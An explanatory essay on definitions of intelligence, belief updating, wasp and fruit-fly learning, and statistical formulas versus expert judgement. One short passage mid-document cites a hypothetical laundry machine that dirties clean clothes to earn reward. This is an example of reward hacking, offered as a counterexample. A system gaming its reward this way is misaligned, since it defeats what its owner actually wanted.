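# Does intelligence require changing one's beliefs on evidence, and can a reward maximiser act unintelligently?

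## Intelligence, belief updating and reward: the terms of the question

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it is warm, and it can do this for twenty years without learning anything. A clever, well-trained heating engineer might decide that a faulty valve is keeping a house cold, replace it, and go on insisting that the valve was the problem when the house stays cold. Most people would call the engineer intelligent but not the thermostat, although the thermostat does its job and the engineer is acting unintelligently here.

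This contrast raises the questions of whether a system that never revises its beliefs can be intelligent, and whether a system that gets as much reward as it can may still behave stupidly. In AI research, reward is a number that a system receives after each step and that measures its progress towards a goal. In people, it is whatever makes an outcome, or even a belief, worth having. The engineer may well be getting reward from sticking to her story if admitting the mistake would lose her the customer.

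Both answers depend heavily on what "intelligent" means, and nobody has yet found a definition that the whole field accepts.

### Two families of definition

Some definitions of intelligence are based on results. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn from reward, pointed out that this leaves open what counts as having a goal, and answered that it depends on the observer. A householder finds it useful to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the room warm, while a repairer thinks about its mechanism instead of a goal. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, notes that this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this reading, McCarthy's definition allows a thermostat a very low degree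 of intelligence.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed a long list of psychologists' definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. In this definition, the achievement sense of intelligence, Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out how the agent achieves its goals. They treat reasoning, planning and learning as capacities that tend to produce intelligence, and allow that other capacities might produce it too, including some that humans lack.

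The other family treats change as central to intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no known procedure for solving its problem, and resources are insufficient when it lacks the time that a known procedure would take. Such a system must rely on its past experience and keep revising. Wang therefore contrasts intelligence with "having a constant and invariant ability", rather than with failure. Such an ability is called instinct in animals and computation in computers. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* makes the same distinction between an instinctive system, which always gives the same solution to the same problem, and an intelligent system, whose solutions change as its experience grows.

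Wang accepts that intelligence does not always lead to success. In a stable environment, instinct is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one, neither is of any use. Wang also defines adaptation as the attempt, not the outcome, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past has behaved intelligently even if the future turns out to be different. Crosby and Shevlin, in a reply titled *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, thought this went a little too far. They wanted task success to count for more, partly because that is closer to how people talk about clever animals and human experts.

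François Chollet, another AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison then has to allow for what each system already knew, because prior knowledge can look like quick learning. A 1994 statement signed by 52 intelligence researchers also ties intelligence to learning, though less firmly. Legg and Hutter quote its definition of intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and "learn quickly and learn from experience". Learning is one item on that list, and the definition leaves open whether a mind without it could still be intelligent. The learning sense of intelligence is the ability to adapt or to acquire new skill from limited experience.

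The definition of intelligence is still disputed. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six definitions and found problems with all of them: scoring well on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting well. Chen argues that adaptation is too broad because bacteria adapt, and bird migration is a successful adaptation that is partly genetically programmed. Defining intelligence as learning efficiency would imply that human intelligence declines with age, since children learn better than adults in many respects.

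Chen objects that defining intelligence by reward favours greed, since a child who grabs one marshmallow immediately scores higher than a child who waits for more. This objection works against a definition that scores each moment separately, but it is much weaker against one that counts total reward, because the child who waits gets more in total. Chen instead defines intelligence as the ability to predict, combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. There is no sign of consensus on that definition either. In a 2018 survey that Chen cites, researchers and engineers rated nine definitions, and Wang's did best, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing.

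The choice of definition can settle the first question before anyone examines a system. In the learning sense, a system that never updates is unintelligent by definition, however well it performs. In the achievement sense, the question becomes a factual one about how many environments an unchanging rule can cope with, and how well. Legg and Hutter give an example that counts against unchanging rules. If someone altered the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people reworked it. This shows why learning usually helps, but not that intelligence requires it. Two people who use different definitions can agree on everything that Deep Blue does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

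In practice the families overlap. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. This is very close to the learning sense, even though the same paper gave the achievement sense its standard wording. Sutton likewise calls both learning and having a goal central parts of the mind in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

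### What updating a belief involves

Updating means changing a degree of belief in response to evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, is the usual standard for how much to change it. The rule starts from a prior, the degree of belief someone holds before seeing the evidence.

Suppose the engineer begins undecided, with a prior of 50% that the valve is faulty. She runs a test that gives the right answer 75% of the time, whether the valve is faulty or sound, and the test points to a fault. Bayes' rule takes the probability of getting that result from a faulty valve and divides it by the probability of getting it at all:

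(0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75

Her belief should rise to 75%. Now she runs a second test, equally reliable and with no tendency to go wrong in the same cases as the first, and it points to a sound valve. The 75% is her new prior:

(0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.5

She should now be back at 50%, because the two results were equally strong and pointed in opposite directions. If she stays at 75%, she has ignored evidence.

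The prior matters more than this example shows, because a person can be stubborn by starting out too sure as well as by refusing to update. If she had started at 99%, one test pointing to a sound valve would have brought her down only to about 97%. She would have followed the rule exactly, though she might have looked stubborn to an onlooker. If she had started at 100%, no test of this kind could have moved her, because the rule multiplies the alternative's probability by the strength of the evidence, and that probability would have been zero.

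Legg and Hutter base the choice of prior on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answer 10, but a polynomial can produce the same four numbers and then 58. The evidence fits both answers, so the preference for 10 must come from something other than the evidence. Legg and Hutter build the same preference for simplicity into a formula for intelligence, which gives more weight to success in simple environments.

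Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to the quality of decisions but reject this part of it. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones, and they complain that "simplicity" means different things to different people. Wang has a more basic doubt about Bayes' rule as a standard. A system short of time cannot keep all its beliefs consistent with one another, and in Wang's view Bayes' rule cannot describe some of the revisions it makes.

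### Agents, rewards and policies

Legg and Hutter illustrate the vocabulary of reward with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the coins on the table are its observation, and the dollar or nothing is its reward. A policy is a complete rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far.

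One policy is to guess "one head" every time. With fair coins it is right half the time and earns 50 cents a round on average, and no other policy does better on average. This is a fixed rule, meaning that experience does not change it while it is in use. Another player counts the heads and changes the guess if the coins look biased. With fair coins the counting gains nothing, and an unlucky run might lead this player to a worse guess. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and exactly one head in only 32%, so a player who has learned to guess "two heads" earns twice as much as one who always guesses "one head".

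"Count the heads, and switch if they look biased" is a single rule that someone could write down in full before the first toss. The rule stays the same while the player's estimate of the coins changes. Whether a system counts as fixed can therefore depend on whether one is describing its whole policy or its beliefs at a given moment.

In the coin game, the player gets the same evidence whatever the guess, because both coins are shown. Often, though, an agent can find out what an action does only by trying it. Exploration means taking an action to learn from it, even though another action is expected to earn more reward now. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with one that spends 80 rounds trying things out, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 and the other agent about 90. The explorer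 is still behind at round 300, so an observer who stopped there would have judged it less intelligent, but it catches up around round 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at round 1,000.

A reward maximiser is an agent that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most total reward. Because it acts on expectations, it can choose intelligently and still get a bad result. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes, without knowing that a yes to this one will get them shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

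That makes it harder to say what counts as acting stupidly, since a bad result alone does not prove it. Dominitz and Manski offer a minimum standard. An action is dominated if some other available action does at least as well in every situation the agent considers possible, and better in at least one. They call it "unintelligent" to choose a dominated action on purpose, but see no single best way to choose among the remaining actions.

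In a conversation that AIhub published, Sutton accepted as "not unfair" the suggestion that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general enough setting will become generally intelligent. Chen's counterexample is a laundry machine that earns its reward by washing dirty clothes and so starts dirtying the clean ones. The machine does very well judged by its reward, but it behaves idiotically judged by what its owner wanted, which was clean clothes.

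### Where updating can happen

For the player who always guesses "one head", the guess is a good one if the coins are fair, and perhaps a designer worked out the odds beforehand and built it in. Evolution can do a similar job for an animal by keeping the inborn responses that helped earlier generations survive. In both cases, the adjustment came before the individual system began to act. Wang does not count evolution as intelligence because its changes arise without regard to experience, with selection then keeping some of them, and because Wang's definition concerns what happens within the lifetime of a single system.

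The player might instead have learned the guess in training, over a thousand practice rounds, and then stopped learning before playing for money. Chen observes that most AI systems likewise learn in a training phase and afterwards repeat what they learned. Or the player might keep counting heads during the real game, which is updating during use. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’*, an article from the Canadian institute where Sutton works, argues that a general artificial intelligence would need to update during use, because people learn on the fly and cannot pause the world whenever they meet something new. Insects, statistical formulas, game-playing programs and people differ in when they update, and some do not update at all during use.

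## Fruit flies and digger wasps: when fixed behaviour beats learning

For decades, the best-known example of an animal that does not update on evidence was the digger wasp Sphex. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and stores it underground as food for her young. Before dragging the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes inside briefly, apparently to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she comes out, drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular version of the story, she never pulls the cricket straight in, and one wasp repeated the procedure forty times.

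The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story this way in a 1963 book about the brain, and Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who both wrote about the mind, made it famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the word in a 1984 book on free will to name a common fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Every wasp he tested in his first colony kept going back in alone. In another colony of the same species, the wasps did this two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in. A third colony behaved like the first. Fabre decided, without saying why, that the wasps that kept repeating the routine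 were the normal case.

Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, repeated the test around 1900 with a related species. Their wasp dropped the routine after four moves on the first day and after seven on the last. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his likely source, a popular biology book from 1931, gives it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

Jane Brockmann's 1985 test is the most systematic one that Keijzer describes. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps went back in to check all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The wasps varied too much for the story to be true of all Sphex wasps, but the twelve that kept checking show that it is exaggerated rather than invented.

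The checking may also be more useful than it looks. Brockmann thought it helped keep prey from jamming in the burrow. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed some of them use the visit to turn round, so they come out head first and ready to grab the prey. Repeating the visit takes only a little time, which may be worth it to avoid getting the prey stuck.

A close relative of Sphex updates on how much food her young have left but hardly at all on how to get a caterpillar into the nest, so it is misleading to call the whole animal fixed or flexible. She feeds the young in several nests over a number of days. In the 1930s and 1940s, Baerends and his wife replaced the nests with plaster copies so that they could change the number of caterpillars inside. A single inspection determined how much food the wasp brought for the rest of that day, and even the next. Yet when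 Baerends kept moving her caterpillar away from the entrance, she repeated her routine up to twenty times.

### When learning pays

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens proposed an explanation for why animals learn about some things and not others. As *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises it, learning has an evolutionary advantage when events change between generations but are regular within a generation. An inborn response is enough if nothing changes between generations, and if things change too fast within a lifetime, what an animal learned yesterday doesn't help it today.

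A simplified example makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a fruit fly can lay her eggs on oranges or pineapples, and only one of them is good for her young in any given generation. Flies with a fixed preference pick the right fruit with probability f. Flies that learn pick the right one with probability r, which measures how reliable their experience is. Learning also has a cost, c, in time, energy and early mistakes, measured here in the same units as success. Learning wins only if

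r − c > f

Suppose experience is right 80% of the time and learning lowers the score by 0.1, so a learner's net score is 0.7. If the better fruit changes at random from one generation to the next, a fixed preference is right half the time and scores 0.5, so the learner does better. If oranges are better in nine generations out of ten, an inborn preference for oranges scores 0.9, and the learner does worse. This would be true even without the penalty for learning, because experience is wrong more often than the inborn preference.

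This assumes that the learner simply follows her experience. A cleverer fly could start with a 90% prior in favour of oranges and use Bayes' rule. If her experience then pointed to pineapples, her confidence in oranges would fall to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

She would still choose oranges. Her belief has changed, as it should, but her behaviour has not, so she has used resources to learn something that doesn't help her. By the same calculation, contrary experience should change her choice only when r is greater than f, so even an ideal updater gains nothing from updating here unless her experience is more reliable than her inborn preference.

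The inequality is only a rough guide, because it averages over generations. Averaging works if a fly that chooses the wrong fruit loses some of her offspring, but not if she loses all of them. A family line that chose correctly for nine generations would still go extinct if it left no survivors in the tenth.

### Breeding flies that learn

Researchers can test this with fruit flies because a new generation takes only two weeks. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes how he and Tadeusz Kawecki created conditions that should favour learning. They offered flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies also contained quinine, which flies find unpleasant. Mery and Kawecki then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine, and did so again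 three hours later. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the flavour that had not contained quinine.

The safe flavour alternated between orange and pineapple each generation, so any fixed preference was right only every other generation. A fly could do better only by remembering which flavour had tasted bad. Eight populations lived under this regime, and eight control populations never encountered quinine.

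At first, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies consistently avoided the flavour that had contained it. They also learned to avoid apple or tomato jelly, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment. Mery estimated that by generation 23 the improved learning gave the selected flies a 15% advantage in reproductive success over the control flies.

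The control flies could learn too, but more slowly. One 45-minute exposure to quinine changed where the selected flies laid their eggs, while the control flies needed three or five exposures. After seven exposures, the two groups responded about equally. The selected flies also remembered for longer. They still avoided the bad flavour three hours after training, when the control flies no longer showed any effect.

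The improvement in learning came with a disadvantage at the larval stage. Mery put ten eggs from the selected or control flies in a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain and counted the survivors. With plenty of yeast, the two groups did equally well, but when food was short, larvae from the selected populations did worse than control larvae. The difference persisted when the populations were crossed, so inbreeding is an unlikely explanation. The disadvantage appears before the flies have had anything to learn as adults, so in a perfectly predictable world they would suffer it without any benefit. In a separate experiment, flies that repeatedly had to learn also laid fewer eggs.

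Other experiments also found that better learning has drawbacks, though not always large ones. *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) reports that flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives, and that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. The drawbacks seem smaller in a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of other insects. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* (2018), researchers trained female wasps to associate yellow or blue with a place to lay, and bred only from those that chose the right colour the next day. The wasps learned markedly better within ten generations. Yet *What are the costs of learning?* (2019) found only modest trade-offs in wasps bred for fast learning, and their brains were no larger. In the inequality, a smaller c makes learning beneficial in more environments,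 but never where f is greater than r.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested the two sides of the condition against each other over 30 generations of fruit flies. They varied how constant the best choice was (f) and how reliable the flies' experience was (r). Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two, as the theory predicts, and neither was enough to predict it alone. This is the strongest evidence in this section that selection can favour not learning.

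Another of Mery's experiments suggests that stable conditions don't always favour fixed behaviour. This time the same flavour was the right one in every generation. Some populations were again warned by quinine in the wrong flavour, while others could rely only on their inborn preferences. The populations that got the warning still evolved better learning.

According to Mery, learning still helps as long as the inborn preference is imperfect. Flies from the original stock laid roughly 58% of their eggs on orange, so where pineapple was the right choice, their inborn preference was right only about 42% of the time. The relevant f is the success rate of the flies' current preference, and selection can take many generations to produce a good one. Learning may speed this up, since the pineapple populations that got the warning evolved a stronger inborn preference for pineapple than those that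 did not.

Evidence from outside these experiments is suggestive but not decisive. The New York Times (2014) reported that when Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy, the flies became worse at learning after a few dozen generations. This might be because poor learners avoided the drawbacks of learning, or just because poor learning no longer mattered much. *The quick are the dead* (2018) found that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild, but this is a correlation, and their slowness may not be why.

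Direct tests are few and hard to do. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that comparisons between living species depend on assumptions about past environments that are often impossible to check. Breeding experiments avoid that problem but are easily disrupted. Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved flies when it shut down during the pandemic, according to its web page *experimental evolution of cognition*.

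### Whether a lineage can update

Past results shaped a fly's inborn preference, even though she did not learn it, because selection kept what worked for her ancestors. One might describe this as updating by the lineage rather than by the fly.

The arithmetic makes this more than a loose comparison. Suppose half the flies in a population prefer oranges and half prefer pineapples, and each fly inherits its preference. In a generation when oranges are better, the flies that prefer oranges leave three offspring for every one left by the others. The share that prefers oranges becomes

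(3 × 0.5) / (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.75

This is the same calculation that took the heating engineer from 50% to 75% after her first test. If pineapples are then better by the same margin for one generation, the share returns to 50%, as her estimate did after the second test. A preference that no fly has stays at zero however useful it would be, much like a prior of zero, unless a mutation introduces it.

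But it is hard to say who holds the belief that supposedly changed. Three quarters of the flies prefer oranges and the rest prefer pineapples, but no fly is 75% confident in oranges or acts as if it were. Wang's reason for not counting evolution as intelligence applies here too, since mutations arise without regard to experience. The proportions can also change for reasons unrelated to fruit. An insecticide accident in Mery's laboratory cut one population to about 20 adults, and in a group that small an inborn preference can become common or rare by chance.

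In the alternating experiment, selection favoured orange in one generation and pineapple in the next. After 46 generations, the flies' inborn preference was still no different from that of the control flies. A newborn fly inherited no useful clue about which flavour to choose, but she could get one from a few hours of her own experience.

Those generations did make her better at learning. Selection can also shape what an animal learns from. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014), flies evolved over 40 generations to learn better from whichever kind of cue, smell or sight, had been reliable. An inherited tendency to trust smell over sight works much like a prior, even though the fly didn't get it from its own experience.

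So the lineage adapts, and in simple cases its adaptation follows the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, but calling this updating implies beliefs that nothing in the population holds. The fly herself has only a fixed rule, an inborn liking for oranges. That rule works in very few environments, so she counts as only slightly intelligent even in the achievement sense.

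## Statistical formulas against expert judgement

Like an inborn liking for oranges, a formula that predicts whether a prisoner will break parole is a fixed rule, though for a larger problem. It adds up a few facts about the prisoner the same way every time, and its mistakes don't change how it treats the next case. Researchers have compared such formulas with trained experts for about a century. The experts can learn from every case they see, but they have usually done no better than the formulas, and often worse.

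One of the earliest comparisons comes from Illinois in the 1920s, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board. As Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, only one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did.

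Burgess then compared his score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, using 1,000 men who had come before the board. He predicted success for anyone with ten points or more. These predictions were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. His predictions of failure were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The score at least matched both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction. It also gave a prediction for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in difficult cases.

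The American psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this study and about a dozen others in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He deliberately limited his question to cases with only a few possible outcomes, in which the expert and the formula get the same data and differ only in how they combine it. The expert combines it informally, while the formula uses steps that a computer could follow. Meehl concluded that the formula would never do worse than the expert on such questions, but he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones.

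Later research has mostly supported him. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. In the count Recht gives, the formula was clearly better in 46% of cases, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in less than 6%, or about eight studies. Other ways of counting lower the formulas' share of clear wins to 33%. Recht also cites a 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistics, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician. Even when the two are about equally accurate, a formula costs much less than a psychiatrist.

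Recent research on courts is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of work on algorithms and judges, describes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of judges' decisions about whom to release before trial. In a simulation, replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's gave better results on crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, and reduced racial disparities. The judges struggled most with high-risk defendants, apparently because they gave too much weight to striking details that predicted little. In another comparison in the survey, however, recommendations from the PSA, a risk score for defendants, produced more errors and more false alarms about reoffending than judges deciding alone, and would have imposed cash bail more harshly than necessary.

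### When the weights hardly matter

Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula can often beat an expert even when no one has worked out exactly how much each fact should count.

In one of his examples, Dawes wanted to predict how professors would later rate graduate students admitted to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. He used an exam score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's first college was. He measured success by correlation, which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to the outcome and 1 when they match it perfectly. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, though only 23 of the 111 students had comparable ratings. Regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases, had a correlation of 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to. Putting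 the three facts on a common scale and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.48.

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also tried random weights. For each of five tasks, they generated 10,000 formulas, fixing only the direction in which each fact counted. For example, higher grades always helped an applicant. The correlations were as follows.

| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
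|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

On average, random weights beat the judges in four tasks and tied in the fifth. Equal weights beat them in all five.

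The judges in both grade-prediction tasks were graduate students, not experts. But the psychosis task used 29 clinical psychologists, and only five of them did better than equal weights. In a bankruptcy study that Dawes describes, 43 experienced loan officers correctly classified 74% of 60 firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy. Classifying them by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was 80% accurate, and only nine of the officers did better.

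Random weights work this well because different sets of weights often give similar answers. Suppose one formula counts exam scores twice as much as grades, and another does the opposite. If scores and grades are unrelated, the two formulas' results still have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation is higher if students with high scores also tend to have good grades. Getting the weights somewhat wrong therefore reduces accuracy only a little, though treating good grades as a bad sign would reduce it far more.

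Even a random formula therefore uses some expertise, because someone had to know which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thinks people are good at this and bad at combining the facts. Dawes and Corrigan write that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add." In a 1972 study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

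### Inconsistent experts and too little data

When people combine facts in their heads, much of the error comes from not doing it the same way each time. Dawes reports a test in which researchers fitted a formula to an expert's own past predictions. They used no data on the real outcomes, so the formula captured only how the expert usually weighs the facts. It still predicted better than the judges it imitated in all five tasks. In the Illinois task, its correlation was 0.50, against 0.33 for the judges.

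The formula probably predicts better than the expert because it applies the expert's usual weights without the day-to-day variation. The particular weights seem to have mattered little, since random ones did about as well. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which most of the loan officers predicted better than the formulas modelled on them. When another researcher rescaled the financial ratios and repeated the analysis, most of the formulas did better than the officers.

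A small example shows what inconsistency costs. Suppose 30% of prisoners with a certain record reoffend. A formula predicts 30% for all of them. An expert looks at the same facts and says 50% on some days and 10% on others, which is also 30% on average if both kinds of day are equally common. Score each prediction by its squared distance from what happened, counting 1 for a new crime and 0 for none, so that a lower score is better. The formula's average is

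0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

The expert's is 0.25 on both kinds of day. These prisoners all have the same record, so the extra 0.04 comes entirely from the expert's inconsistency.

Statisticians divide prediction error into parts in the same way:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions vary around their own average. Noise is the part of the error that nobody could have predicted from the data. In the example, the noise is 0.21, the bias is zero and the expert's variance is 0.04.

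A method that learns from data has variance too, because its answer depends on which cases it happened to see. For example, a heating engineer might have to quote the hours for a repair when half of all repairs take 8 hours and half take 12. The right quote is the average, 10. An engineer who always quotes 9 has a bias of 1 and no variance, which adds 1 to her squared error. Another engineer quotes the average of his past jobs. He has no bias, but after one job he will quote either 8 or 12, so his variance is 4. After n jobs it is 4/n. His expected squared error is therefore larger than hers until he has done four jobs, equal to hers at four, and smaller from the fifth on. The noise adds 4 to both errors, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

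The fixed rule is more accurate early on only because 9 is close to the truth. If the first engineer had always quoted 5, her bias would have added 25 to her average squared error, and a single past job would have been a better guide.

Dawes's results fit this account. According to the research he cites, regression needs 15 to 20 cases per fact to predict new cases better than equal weights do. Regression predicted better in the psychosis task, which had 78 patients per test score (861 patients and 11 scores), while equal weights predicted better in the grade-prediction tasks, which had nine students per fact (90 students and ten facts).

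Investing can require far more data than this. An investor who knew the average return of every asset, how much each one fluctuates and how they move together could calculate the best way to divide her money. But she has to estimate these from past returns. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 models for dividing the money against the rule of putting an equal share into each asset. Across seven datasets, no model was consistently better than equal shares on return for the risk taken, on how much that return was worth to a cautious investor, or on how much trading it required.

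An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), contains an example of what goes wrong. Two assets are equally good. Both return 8% a year on average and are equally risky, and they move almost in step, with a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% by mistake. For two equally risky assets, the standard calculation makes each share proportional to the asset's own expected return minus the correlation times the other's:

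first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives 635% and −535%. The investor should apparently borrow and sell more than five times her wealth in the second asset, then put the proceeds and all her own money into the first. The right choice was to split her money equally, which she could have done without looking at the returns.

For 25 American assets, the basic model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to beat equal shares. For 50 assets, it would need more than 6,000 months. Investors usually have 60 or 120. DeMiguel and colleagues use the equal-shares rule only as a benchmark and do not recommend it as a strategy. They expect the models to do better than the rule when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best mix is much better than an equal one.

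### A fixed rule whose forecast moves

The equal-shares rule ignores all past returns, but other fixed rules respond to every new piece of evidence. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compares one such rule, a single sentence long, with Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu.

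Google's engineers had chosen 45 variables from 50 million search queries. In a test on 2007 and 2008, the model's estimates correlated at 0.97 with the official flu figures. It then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, which began outside the usual winter season. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, and from August 2011 to September 2013 the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. After two more revisions, Google shut the service down in 2015.

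The one-sentence rule was that this week's share would equal the most recent official figure. Between 2007 and 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google. Those errors are based on the final official figures, which were revised after publication and so were not available to forecasters at the time. With the figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule was clearly more accurate than Google's model, but not more accurate than learning methods in general. A regression on the same single figure, with its two weights re-estimated every week, did about as well on the final figures and slightly better on the first-published ones, with an average error of 0.24.

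Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the rule's simplicity. It has nothing to estimate, so it has no variance from fitting past data. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, thinks the reason is its adaptability. Suppose flu visits jump from 2% to 5% and stay there. A model with the old average built in will be wrong by 3 points every week until someone corrects it, while the one-sentence rule will be wrong by 3 points only once.

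But if the figure only fluctuates at random around a steady level, the rule carries last week's fluctuation into this week's forecast, which doubles the variance of its errors. The rule also fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, its forecast will always be half the true figure. Katsikopoulos and colleagues responded in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* by proposing another rule, which also takes the recent trend into account.

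Castle's explanation seems better here, because always predicting 2% would be just as simple and would have failed. Like the coin player's policy of counting heads, the one-sentence rule never changes, but its forecast changes every week. Bayes' rule would give the same forecast if the official figure were exact and flu were equally likely to rise or fall from its latest level. Google's model was also fixed between revisions and constantly received new data, but the link between searches and illness was unreliable, partly because news reports led healthy people to search for flu.

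### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula correctly gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will predict that he stays at home, but the formula has no variable for broken legs, so it still gives 90%.

Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but he said someone should count how often they are right when they overrule the formula. Over 100 Fridays, a formula that always predicts the cinema is right 90 times. Suppose an expert overrules it on ten of those Fridays. If Glotz stays at home on eight of the ten, the expert corrects eight mistakes and adds two, which raises the number of correct predictions to 96. If he stays at home on only four, the number falls to 88. Overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the expert is right more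 than half the time when doing so, and an expert who overrules it on an ordinary Friday has only a 10% chance of being right.

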